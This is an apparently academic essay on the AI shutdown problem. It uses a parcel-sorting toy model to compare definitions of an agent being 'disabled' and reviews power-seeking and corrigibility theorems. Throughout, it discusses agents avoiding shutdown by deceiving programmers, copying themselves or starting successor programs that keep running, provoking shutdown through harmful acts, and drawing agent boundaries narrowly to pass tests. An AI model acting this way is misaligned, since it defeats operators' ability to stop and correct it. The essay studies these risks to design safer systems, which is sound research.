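# Defining when an AI system has been disabled, and what each definition implies about incentives to avoid shutdown

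## The shutdown problem and a small model for studying it

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when its operators tell it to, does nothing to prevent or provoke that instruction, and otherwise does its job well. In this literature, an agent is any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, or a language model fixing bugs in a company's code unsupervised. AI safety researchers have worked on the problem since the late 2000s, mostly on why an agent might resist being shut down and how to build one that does not. They have done much less work on what it means for the agent to be off.

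*Shutdown* is an event, such as a button press or a termination command. It is meant to leave the agent *disabled*, which roughly means that what the agent does no longer makes a difference. A shutdown can fail to disable the agent, for example when an operator kills a program on one machine while a copy of it keeps running on another.

### Why an agent may gain by staying on

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep thinking machines subservient (quoted in *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The standard argument that this may not be so easy comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007; published in a conference volume in 2008). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will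 be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. These drives include self-protection, acquiring resources and guarding the system's goals against modification.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates the incentive to avoid shutdown with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more games, so by its own measure of success, any action that lets someone turn it off scores very badly and any action that prevents this scores well. The argument doesn't require the robot to fear death or have a survival instinct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also stress that a robot could be indifferent between life and death, all else being equal, and still have reason to avoid being off whenever that meant failing at its task. The best-known version comes from their co-author Stuart Russell, who says that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

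The argument assumes that no chess gets played once the robot is off. But Omohundro also predicts that the robot will try to break into other machines and copy itself. If a copy keeps playing, turning off the original prevents much less chess, so how much the robot stands to lose depends on what keeps running after the shutdown.

The argument has other limits. Russell claimed it for "more or less" any definite objective, and Conitzer (2026) emphasizes that qualification in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, because an agent whose main goal is to get itself turned off is an obvious exception. Conitzer proposes building such an agent on purpose, as a failsafe. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects more broadly that an agent may have many goals at once, and that some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against staying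 on. Showing that self-preservation helps with one goal therefore doesn't show that it helps with the whole set. To conclude that an agent is likely to resist shutdown because staying on is useful for chess, one has to say what else the agent values and how heavily.

That seems right, and it turns a sweeping prediction into a conditional one. The prediction now depends on the agent's *shutdown incentive*, which is the value it expects if it stays on minus the value it expects if it is disabled. The agent gains by avoiding shutdown when this difference is positive and by causing shutdown when it is negative. Elliott Thornley turned this symmetry into a theorem in 2024.

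### What a corrigible agent would do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its present form. It defines a *corrigible* system as one that cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, despite the incentives just described, and sets out four criteria. A corrigible agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system even as it builds new subsystems or rewrites itself, so any new agent it creates must be corrigible too.

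Soares and colleagues wanted to remove the incentive for bad behaviour, because they thought it was hopeless to forbid each behaviour separately. An agent that is penalized for "deception" still gains by finding a way to mislead people that the written definition doesn't cover, so its designers have built a machine that searches for ways around them.

To study this they shrank it to three steps. The agent takes an action. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Then the agent takes a final action. Throughout, it maximises the expectation of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every way the three steps might go. The programmers have a first, possibly mistaken attempt at a utility function for the agent's ordinary work, and they want to combine it with one that rewards shutting down. The combined function should meet five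 demands:

1. It gives the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives no reason to cause the press.
4. It gives reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it has the agent pursue its ordinary work.

The second and third demands are already hard to meet together. Suppose the function assigns a fixed value to shutting down after a press. If that value is too low, the agent will do its work somewhat less well to keep the programmers from pressing the button, for instance by deceiving them. If it is too high, the agent gains from a press, and if it cannot reach the button itself, it might deliberately do something harmful to alarm the programmers into pressing it. Soares and colleagues found no function that met all five demands. Eight years later, Carey and Everitt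 (2023), in *Human Control*, reviewed the proposals made since and found none that gave a system the incentive to accept correction across a range of plausible toy examples.

### What "off" leaves open

A function that rewards shutting down needs a list of the final actions that count as shutting down. Soares and colleagues assumed such a list, and said in a footnote that the assumption was unrealistic. For an agent confined to a single computer that has had little contact with the outside world, the list is just suspending to disk and cutting the power. But they also imagined an agent that has started constructing a building. If it gives up control of all its heavy machinery as soon as the signal arrives, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to dismantle what it started, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days, and during that time it is hard to describe it as shut down.

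Carey and Everitt wrote in 2023 that the definition of shutdown had "only received limited attention". Pulling the plug works for simple systems, but it could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network and useless for one that has outsourced its work to other agents. Ideally, they wrote, an agent being shut down should "cease its influence on the world" and responsibly hand control back to the user.

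This states the aim well, but it does not work as a definition. A wall that the agent built last week will keep standing and blocking the light whatever anyone does to the agent. If that counts as influence, nothing that has ever acted can be disabled. Otherwise, the definition must specify which influence counts, on what, and from what moment. Carey and Everitt did not address this in their own model, which uses a single variable to record whether the system and any subagents have shut down.

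Other formal work simplifies shutdown in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assign a utility of zero to the outcome in which the robot is off and do not analyze that outcome further. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents shutdown with a variable that is 1 if the agent is shut down and 0 if not. Tests on real systems also need a practical stand-in. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) counted a model as stopped when it returned the action TERMINATE, and found that current models sometimes fail to comply with shutdown requests. A yes-or-no variable is enough for studying whether an agent obeys, but it does not help decide whether obeying produced the result the operators needed.

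Lawmakers face the same problem. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists what counts as a safe state among the questions such rules rarely answer. It begins with the red button beside an escalator, where the meaning of stopping is obvious. A process plant is a harder case because it has to be shut down in sequence, and a railway is harder still because it is a network. With AI agents, the work may be spread over many machines and owners, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

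### States, rewards and interventions

To define "no longer makes a difference" exactly, we need a few terms, mostly from the theory of sequential decisions. Our example is an agent that sorts parcels in a depot.

The *state* is everything about the depot that affects what can happen next, such as which parcels are waiting and whether the conveyor belt is running. An *action* is what the agent chooses to do at one step, such as sending a parcel left. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action for every situation it may observe, such as "heavy parcels left, all others right". After each action, the depot moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step, such as 1 for a parcel in the correct bin and 0 otherwise. If the current state and action are enough to determine the probabilities of the next state and reward,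 the set-up is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount* is the factor by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. With a discount of 0.9, a parcel sorted now counts for 1, one sorted at the next step for 0.9, and one sorted the step after that for 0.81. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state on. A depot with a working belt has a high value under a sensible policy and a low value under a policy of never touching a parcel.

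An *absorbing state* is one that the process never leaves once it has entered. For example, a sorting arm with a burnt-out motor is in an absorbing state if its depot has no mechanic. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh distinguish this from a *terminating* state, which ends the episode. The difference matters for shutdown because time continues in an absorbing state and rewards may keep arriving, whereas the model leaves out everything that happens after a terminating state.

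The last piece of notation, from the study of causation, is the *intervention*. Written do(X = x), it sets the variable X to the value x from outside, in place of whatever process normally determines it. In the formal version that Carey and Everitt use, the constant x replaces the function that produces X. This differs from learning that X has the value x. If the depot's stop button is down, one can infer that somebody saw something wrong, perhaps smoke. Under do(button = pressed), one can't infer this, because nothing in the depot led to the press. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes an agent that acts as though the button will "magically" change, with no cause anywhere in the universe, which is roughly what the notation means.

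Interventions matter here because "makes a difference" is a causal phrase. To find out whether the sorting agent's choice affects where a parcel ends up, we compare which bin the parcel lands in under do(action = left) and do(action = right). Watching an agent that always goes left would not be enough, because we would never see where the parcel ends up when the agent goes right.

### Five ways the button press might turn out

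Now a model small enough to work through by hand. While the sorting agent is on and working, it earns a reward of 1 at every step, for ever, with a discount of 0.9. The value of staying on is therefore

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

The sum is finite because each term is 10% smaller than the one before, and the first seven steps make up just over half of it. If the reward at every step is r instead of 1, each term is multiplied by r, so the total is 10 × r.

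Once someone presses the stop button, the depot is permanently in one of five conditions, each of which a reasonable person might call "disabled".

| Condition | What happens from then on | Reward per step | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FROZEN | Nothing changes | 0 | 0 |
| DRIFTING | The world flips at random between a state paying 1 and a state paying 0, whatever the agent does | 0.5 on average | 5 |
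| CONFINED | The agent can switch a lamp on and off, and nothing else | 0 | 0 |
| SUCCESSOR | The agent's own actions do nothing, but a program it started earlier keeps working | 0.8 | 8 |
| BACKED UP | Another controller finishes the work whenever the agent does not | 1 | 10 |

A parcel in the right bin earns the same reward whether the agent, a program, or chance put it there. This is a natural choice of goal for the agent, since most people who set up a sorting system care about whether the parcels get sorted. It is also why three of the five conditions have a value above zero.

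FROZEN extends the simple case that Soares and colleagues began with, a single computer with its power cut, so that the belt, the parcels and everything else stop too. Real depots do not stop completely like this. In DRIFTING, the agent controls nothing, but the world keeps changing. At every step, including the first, a fair coin flip determines whether the belt carries its parcel to the right bin, whatever the agent does. The average reward is half a unit per step, for an expected total of 5.

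In CONFINED, the operators have cut the agent off from the belt and the bins, so no parcels get sorted. Its only remaining output is a lamp on the wall. The lamp matters only if someone is looking at it, and no reward in the current model depends on it.

In SUCCESSOR, the agent writes a small sorting program and starts it on another machine before the button is pressed. The button cuts off the agent but not the program, which sorts a little less well and earns 0.8 per step. From here on, a *successor* is any system that the agent sets up and that keeps acting after the agent has been disabled; much of the literature calls this a *subagent*. Carey and Everitt worried about this kind of outsourcing. Conitzer raises a stranger variant, in which an agent whose goal is to be shut down first launches other powerful systems to make sure that its shutdown has succeeded.

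BACKED UP differs from the rest because the agent can still choose whether to sort a parcel. If it leaves the parcel, a second controller sorts it correctly within the same step, so the right bin fills at the same rate either way. Engineers build this kind of redundancy for ordinary reasons unrelated to shutdown. The condition is worth 10, the same as staying on.

The discount factor of 0.9 is arbitrary, but the choice matters little. Each condition has a constant expected reward per step, so a more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, would value each of them, and staying on, ten times as highly and would rank them in the same order.

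## Choosing what the agent's actions must stop affecting

An agent is disabled with respect to an outcome variable if every policy open to it gives the same probability distribution over that variable. The *outcome variable* is the part of the world that the agent's actions are required to stop affecting, such as the bin each parcel ends up in. Write Y for the outcome variable, and π₁ and π₂ for any two policies the agent could follow from now on. Then the agent is disabled if, whichever two we pick,

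P(Y | do(policy = π₁)) = P(Y | do(policy = π₂)).

DRIFTING shows why the definition compares distributions. Two runs of that depot will almost never put the same parcels in the same places, but each parcel has a one-half chance of reaching the right bin under every policy. The words "from now on" exclude the wall that the agent built last week, because it stands whichever policy the agent follows next.

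Research on *low-impact* AI, meaning systems that do a task while changing little else, uses a similar condition. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) compare the world in which someone switched the AI on with the world in which nobody did, and require any given outcome to be about equally likely in both. But an agent can have a low impact without being disabled, because being disabled depends on what it could do rather than what it does. An agent that holds every control in the depot and touches none of them has a low impact, but it is not disabled because it could start using them.

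Low-impact research also needs a default world for comparison. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review three candidates and find problems with each. For example, if the default is that the agent does nothing from now on, a self-driving car entering a bend is compared with a car that crashes. The definition of disabled avoids this problem because it compares all the policies with one another and treats none as the default.

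If the outcome variable is the bins, all five conditions in the depot count as disabled, even though their value to the agent ranges from 0 to 10. So we can't tell whether an agent gains by avoiding a condition just from knowing that it counts as disabled.

### Which outcome

The strictest choice of outcome variable is the whole world. Armstrong and Levinstein explain that this choice fails because everything anyone does or doesn't do rearranges some particles, and the differences compound over time. In CONFINED, for example, a lit lamp warms the wall behind it. An agent that can still do anything at all therefore doesn't count as disabled under this choice.

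A more convenient choice is whatever the agent's reward depends on, since the designers have already written that down. But this definition leaves out any effects that don't change the reward. Suppose the operators cut the sorting agent off from the belt and the bins but forget the forklift. The reward doesn't depend on the forklift, so the agent counts as disabled even if it drives the forklift through a wall.

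Operators ultimately want to protect whatever people care about, which is the hardest thing to specify. Tracking large objects such as mountains and planets is not an adequate substitute. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI that very slightly unbalances the Earth and so shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, that would be a far larger effect than killing every human.

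Armstrong and Levinstein suggest listing millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, in the hope that no system could gain great power without disturbing some of them. The list can include a whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation, but not the AI's own electricity use, which changes as soon as someone turns the AI on.

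In the depot, changing only the outcome variable is enough to reverse the verdict:

| Condition | Outcome variable | Result under two policies | Disabled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFINED | Number of parcels sorted | None / none | Yes |
| CONFINED | Whether the lamp is lit | Lit / dark | No |
| BACKED UP | Whether each parcel reaches the right bin | Always / always | Yes |
| BACKED UP | Which machine sorted it | The agent / the other controller | No |

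In BACKED UP, the finished work is fixed, but who does it can vary. Often this won't matter to anyone. But if the second controller is expensive to run, an agent that leaves every parcel to it can run up a large bill. Operators who worry about that bill should include it in the outcome variable.

### How long, and how closely

Naiff and Goel point out that any fixed time window misses effects that occur after it ends. Suppose that in CONFINED an engineer visits every Monday and restarts the belt if the lamp is lit. The agent then has no effect on the parcels over a weekend, but over a full week it determines whether they move.

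A very long horizon has the opposite problem, because even trivial actions can eventually have large effects. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger could alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and then swings a very close election. They don't want to count this as a high impact, because many trivial things could have swung the election, so they compare probabilities estimated in advance. The definition of disabled also uses probabilities, so it has to specify whose. A perfect forecaster would know which breakfast elects which candidate, so the AI would not count as disabled under that forecaster's probabilities.

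The next choice is whether the condition has to be permanent. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a shutdown state that the agent can't escape, and the five conditions in the depot are permanent too. Permanence is convenient for proofs, but requiring it means that an ordinary stop button never disables anything, because operators can release it. The 2024 paper also acknowledges that its definition lets an agent resist shutdown for a while, as long as it shuts down later.

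If restarts are allowed, the choice of horizon must account for them. Suppose the operators suspend the agent at midnight and will resume it at eight. It is disabled over a horizon that ends at eight, but not over a longer one, because its policy determines what it will do after it resumes. Armstrong and Levinstein faced a related problem. Their world without the AI is one where the signal to turn it on fails, but people would probably try again, so that world would soon contain the AI.

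Most physical machines also can't be expected to achieve exact equality, so a practical definition needs a tolerance. One measure that Armstrong and Levinstein propose is the largest change in the probability of any single combination of values for the listed variables. This number can be tiny even when the overall effect is large, because the effect may be spread over many combinations. Suppose one policy leads to any of a million equally likely worlds in which the depot is intact, and another to any of a million equally likely worlds in which it has burned down. No single world's probability changes by more than one in a million, even though the choice of policy determines whether the depot burns down.

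A safer measure is the largest change in the probability of any *event*, meaning any collection of worlds, such as all those with a fire. Statisticians call this the total variation distance, and here it is 1, its maximum. Even with this measure, the right tolerance depends on the stakes. A tolerance of 1% would pass an agent that can raise the probability of an event from zero to half a percent, which is fine if the event is a misplaced parcel but probably not if it is a fire.

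### Policies, single actions and overridden commands

Testing an agent's actions one at a time can miss the effect of choosing between them based on what the agent sees. Suppose a coin flip decides where the belt will carry each parcel, as in DRIFTING, but now the agent sees the result first and can reverse it. Half the parcels reach the right bin whether the agent always reverses the result or never does, so neither action seems to make a difference. But an agent that reverses only the wrong results gets every parcel into the right bin, and the condition is worth 10 to it instead of 5.

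Computer security researchers have known this trick since 1990, when Wittbold and Johnson used it to show that a standard test for leaks was too weak. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) gives a version in which a user with access to secrets sees a random bit and then chooses a second bit, and an outsider learns only whether the two differ. The outsider can't work out which bit the user chose, but the user can still send any message by choosing each bit in response to the random one.

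Testing whole policies closes this gap but takes more computation. Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, studied both kinds of test, using sets of possible observations instead of the probabilities in our definition. A computer can carry out either test on any finite system. The memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the system for fixed sequences of actions, but can grow exponentially for strategies that react to observations.

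We must also distinguish the action the agent chooses from the action the machinery carries out. Carey and Everitt separate the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, so their model covers a person who pulls the plug whatever the agent decides. Suppose the depot's stop button activates a controller that replaces each of the agent's commands with "hold still". A tester who moves the arm directly, comparing do(arm = left) with do(arm = right), will find that the parcel still moves and conclude that the agent is not disabled, even though the agent no longer moves the arm. The test should vary the commands the agent issues. These can have effects even when the arm ignores them, for example if an engineer reads the log of blocked commands and acts on it.

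### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, offer a compact way to write down what an agent could do, leaving aside what it wants. A Cartesian frame has three parts: a set of options for the agent, a set of possible states of the environment, and a rule that gives the world resulting from each pair. With few options it fits in a table, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's states as columns and the resulting worlds as entries. Here is one for a single parcel:

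| | Nobody presses | Press, backup takes over | Press, power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sort** | Not pressed, binned by agent | Pressed, binned by agent | Pressed, unsorted |
| **Leave** | Not pressed, unsorted | Pressed, binned by backup | Pressed, unsorted |

Garrabrant calls an agent *powerless outside* a set of worlds S if its choice can matter only within S. More exactly, for any two rows a₀ and a₁ and any column e, if the world a₀·e is outside S, then a₁·e must be the same world.

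Let S be the worlds in which nobody presses the button. The first column lies inside S, so the agent's actions are allowed to affect what happens there. The second and third columns lie outside S, so the two entries in each should match. The third column's entries do match, but the second's differ in who put the parcel in the bin, so this agent is not powerless outside S.

If we stop recording who did the work, both entries in the second column become "pressed, binned", and the agent is powerless outside S. This move to a *coarser* set of worlds, as Garrabrant and colleagues call it, has the same effect as changing the outcome variable.

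An agent that is powerless outside S can't influence whether anyone presses the button. If it could, for example by pressing the button itself, some column would contain a world where the button is pressed in one row and a world where it isn't in another. These worlds differ and one is outside S, so the agent would fail the condition. This condition is stricter than that of Soares and colleagues, who asked only that the agent have no reason to cause or prevent a press.

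We can check only whether the agent is disabled after the press by dropping the first column and seeing whether the remaining rows match. Garrabrant and colleagues count identical rows as a single act, so a disabled agent has only one act left. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post in Garrabrant's 2020 series developing the framework, describes an agent with a single row as a powerless bystander.

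These tables contain no probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave to future work. Identical rows always give the same distribution, but different rows can too. For example, if the earlier agent that can reverse a coin flip can't see the coin, reversing it still changes where every parcel goes, so the two rows differ in every column. Yet half the parcels reach the right bin in either row, so the agent is disabled by the same-distribution definition. For most purposes that seems the better verdict, since an agent that can't choose which bin a parcel reaches can't use the belt to pursue a goal. But the agent would no longer be disabled if it ever got to see the coin, because it could then control where the parcels go.

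### Where the agent ends

A frame requires a line between the agent and its environment, and nothing in the depot determines where to draw it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is true of agents in general. They cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. In a learning program built on a neural network, the agent might be the whole network and its random number generator, or just the last few layers. The choice can change important quantities, including the best policy.

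Whether an agent is disabled can also depend on what we count as part of the agent. In BACKED UP, the sorting agent alone can't affect whether a parcel reaches the right bin. If we count the agent and the second controller as one agent, that agent is not disabled, because the two could both leave the parcel where it is. In SUCCESSOR, the verdict depends on whether we count the program that the agent started as part of the agent.

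This makes it easy to get a favourable verdict by drawing the line narrowly. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. For shutdown, a sensible rule is to draw the line around everything the operators meant to stop.

### What to write down before testing

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a formal account of what makes something an agent, defines making a difference relative to a chosen output and a chosen time horizon, and compares systems only when such choices match. Tests for being disabled need the same care. Before applying one, write down:

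1. **The agent.** In the depot, this is the sorting agent alone, without the second controller or any program it started.
2. **The outcome variable.** The bin that each parcel ends up in.
3. **The start and the horizon.** From the button press, for ever.
4. **Restarts.** None, by anyone.
5. **The tolerance.** Zero, so the distributions must match exactly.
6. **The options compared.** Whole policies, including those that react to what the agent sees.
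7. **The point of action.** The command that the agent issues, before anything overrides it.
8. **The source of the probabilities.** The depot model itself, including its fair coin.

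## Testing by reachability: which states can still come about

The *reachable set* of a state contains every state that can still come about from it with positive probability. In a finite decision process, a computer can find this set by listing the present state, adding every state that some action could lead to from any state on the list, and repeating until the list stops growing. Under a simple test based on this set, the agent is disabled if no state other than the present one is reachable.

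FROZEN passes, because nothing in that depot will ever change. DRIFTING fails, because both belt states stay reachable, even though the agent has no control over the belt. SUCCESSOR fails too, since the program keeps filling bins. An operator worried about leftover programs might welcome that result, but the test detects change from any source, so a stranger's program or rain dripping through the roof would also make a depot fail.

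The repaired test finds the reachable set for each of the agent's policies separately. The agent is disabled if all these sets are the same.

| Condition | What can still change | Disabled by the simple test? | Disabled by comparing policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FROZEN | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| DRIFTING | The belt, by chance | No | Yes |
| CONFINED | The lamp | No | No |
| SUCCESSOR | The parcels, through the program | No | Yes |
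| BACKED UP | The parcels, and which machine sorts them | No | No |

For CONFINED and BACKED UP, the result again depends on the outcome variable, which in this test is determined by the details a state includes. If the states leave out the lamp and which machine sorted each parcel, both conditions pass the comparison.

Even the repaired test misses some kinds of control, because a reachable set includes every possible state regardless of how likely it is. Suppose the agent in DRIFTING finds a dial that can raise the chance of a parcel reaching the right bin from 50% to 99%. The agent still counts as disabled because both belt states remain reachable at every setting, even though the condition is now worth 9.9 to it instead of 5.

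### Counting visits

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, solve this problem with a finer description. For each policy, they add up the expected number of steps the agent will spend in each state, discounting later steps. They call the result a *visit distribution*. With a discount of 0.9, the visits always add up to 10. In DRIFTING, the visits split 5 and 5 between the two belt states, and with the dial turned all the way up they split 9.9 and 0.1. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward.

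If every policy has the same visit distribution, every policy also has the same value whatever the rewards are, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. In a Markov decision process, policies all have the same visit distribution only when no action in any state the agent can reach changes the probabilities of the next state, because an action that did would change how often some states are visited. Comparing visit distributions therefore gives the same result as the same-distribution definition of disabled when the outcome variable is the whole state.

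Turner and colleagues treat the visit distributions available from a state as the agent's options there. They represent shutdown as an absorbing state, where the agent has only one option.

### Power as average attainable value

Their measure of power is, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals it might have. A goal here is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. If V*(s) is the value of the best policy from state s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and γ is the discount, then

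power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over the reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An absorbing state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If the agent can settle in either of two states, it picks the better one, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. DRIFTING scores 1/2, the same as FROZEN, because an agent that can't influence the belt can't do better than the average reward. Under this measure, changes the agent can't influence don't increase its power.

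The paper's main argument is based on symmetry. For example, an agent might have to choose between two rooms, where the right-hand room offers everything the left-hand room does, plus one extra place to stay. If a reward function makes going left the best choice, swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes going right the best choice, because the agent can do there whatever it would have done on the left. Every reward function that makes left best therefore has a partner that makes right best, so the first group can never outnumber the second, and the extra place to stay allows the second to be larger.

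In the paper, "most" reward functions favour the action with more options in a specific sense. For any reward function, of all the ways to reassign its numbers among the states, at least as many favour that action as favour the other one.

The result relevant to shutdown applies to agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Only where such an agent ends up affects that average, and the off state is one of many places it could end up. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost goes to a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions on the game's states make it best not to die immediately, though few of these functions resemble the game's real score.

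These results assume that the agent follows an optimal policy in a finite world that it can fully observe, and that its rewards depend only on the state. The argument about the two rooms works for any discount, but it needs an exact match between the options on each side, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard to satisfy. The shutdown result needs much less symmetry, but it ignores rewards collected along the way, so it applies only to very patient agents. Turner and colleagues also stress that their theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

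An action that leads to more power doesn't always tend to be the best one, either. In one of the paper's examples, an action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 instead of 2/3, but it is optimal for only a third of reward draws because it is a detour for the rest.

### Four end states

In the smallest useful case, an agent can move in one step to any of four absorbing states, one of which is "off". The four states' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so ties have zero probability.

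Each state has the highest reward in a quarter of the draws, so an optimal agent avoids the off state in 3/4 of them. Listing the reassignments gives the same answer, because off gets the 4 in only six of the 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of the other three states gives an average reward of 3/4 per step, and the off state gives 1/2. The incentive to avoid shutdown is positive on average, but negative in the quarter of draws where off has the highest reward.

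If we drop the label and instead call an agent disabled when it can reach no further states, all four states qualify, because the agent can't leave any of them. An optimal agent therefore ends up disabled in every draw and can't avoid it. The states, the rewards and the agent's choice are the same as before, so the change in definition alone explains why an agent that usually avoided being disabled now never does.

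The broader definition correctly describes what the agent can do after it reaches one of the four states. But suppose those states are "off", "every parcel in the left bin", "every parcel in the right bin" and "depot on fire". An agent that chooses the fire will have no influence afterwards, but it will already have used its influence to burn down the depot. Operators who press a stop button want the agent's influence to end when they press it, with the depot in a condition they can accept.

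The example also shows why patience matters. Suppose the agent can reach the three other end states only through a corridor, which has a random reward of its own. The corridor's reward has little effect on a very patient agent's choice, so that agent still avoids the off state in close to 3/4 of the draws. An agent with a discount of zero compares only the rewards of the off state and the corridor, so it chooses off half the time.

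### Does the count predict anything?

The 3/4 comes from counting end states, and their number depends partly on how someone drew up the model. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, exploits this by replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state could stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

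Adding a lamp is enough to do this in the four-state example. Suppose the off state contains a lamp that the agent can set permanently to any one of nine colours. If each colour has its own independently drawn reward, there are twelve end states, nine of them off, and the optimal agent now chooses off in 3/4 of the draws.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, the danger is easy to fix by building one. If they would instead see that its states are much the same and value them about equally, then counting states is a poor guide to what they would do. The second option seems right to me in this case, because few goals depend on the colour of a lamp in a sealed room, while many depend on what happens outside it.

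 That is an assumption about what agents want, though, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has and is unaffected by the other ways they could have been assigned. If an agent values being off at 3 and nothing else above 2, it will shut down, however many reassignments would have made it stay on. Predicting that agents will avoid shutdown therefore requires an argument that training could easily have produced those other rewards. Thorstad compares this to someone helping an old lady across the street. This person could commit many crimes instead, but adding to the list doesn't make any of them more likely. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the objection, noting that some reassignments may be more likely in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They add that it may be hard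 to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Later work tried to bring the theorems closer to trained systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the argument to agents that don't act optimally. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár (2023) considered an agent that meets an unfamiliar situation after training. They assumed that it is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have led it to perform optimally in training. If the agent is patient, any such function that favours shutdown can be turned into one that doesn't by swapping the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. When there are many states it can keep returning to, shutdown becomes very unlikely.

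In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. The best reply is that ordinary training may contain few shutdown requests to learn from. Thorstad accepts this as a reasonable concern but points out that the theorem doesn't support it.

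In May 2023, Turner joined the critics by adding a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the original result. Turner wrote that the post is correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

### Even odds, or better than even?

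Even granting that an agent's desires are random, Gallow finds no general bias towards survival in *Instrumental Divergence*. In a one-off choice between any two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow does find that these agents lean towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or allow more choices later. But survival need not do any of these things. For example, if the agent is new and disruptive, keeping it running may leave more to chance than turning it off.

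The four end states show how this fits with Turner and colleagues' result. The agent prefers off to any single alternative in half of the draws, as Gallow's theorem requires, but prefers it to all three in only a quarter. If the agent must first choose between "off" and "carry on", and carrying on lets it pick among the other three later, it will carry on in three quarters of the draws. Gallow would count this as a bias towards having more choices. The remaining dispute is whether staying on usually gives an agent more choices.

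*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the best argument that an agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown under this definition. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of *lotteries* it can choose from, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A dead agent has only one lottery left. A living agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and can choose others too. So an agent that maximizes expected utility can do at least as well by surviving as by dying, whatever its goals, and for some goals it can do better. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose survival than death.

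The main question is whether doing nothing while on leads to the same outcomes as being off. Gallow lets the agent have desires about worlds in which it is dead. He pointed out in an online discussion that people can wish never to have been born. An agent that wants to be off can't satisfy that wish by doing nothing while on. The outcomes can also differ for ordinary reasons. Suppose the depot's operators will install a faster sorter, earning 1.2 per step, but only once the agent is off. Being off is then worth 12 to the agent and staying on is worth 10, so its shutdown incentive is −2.

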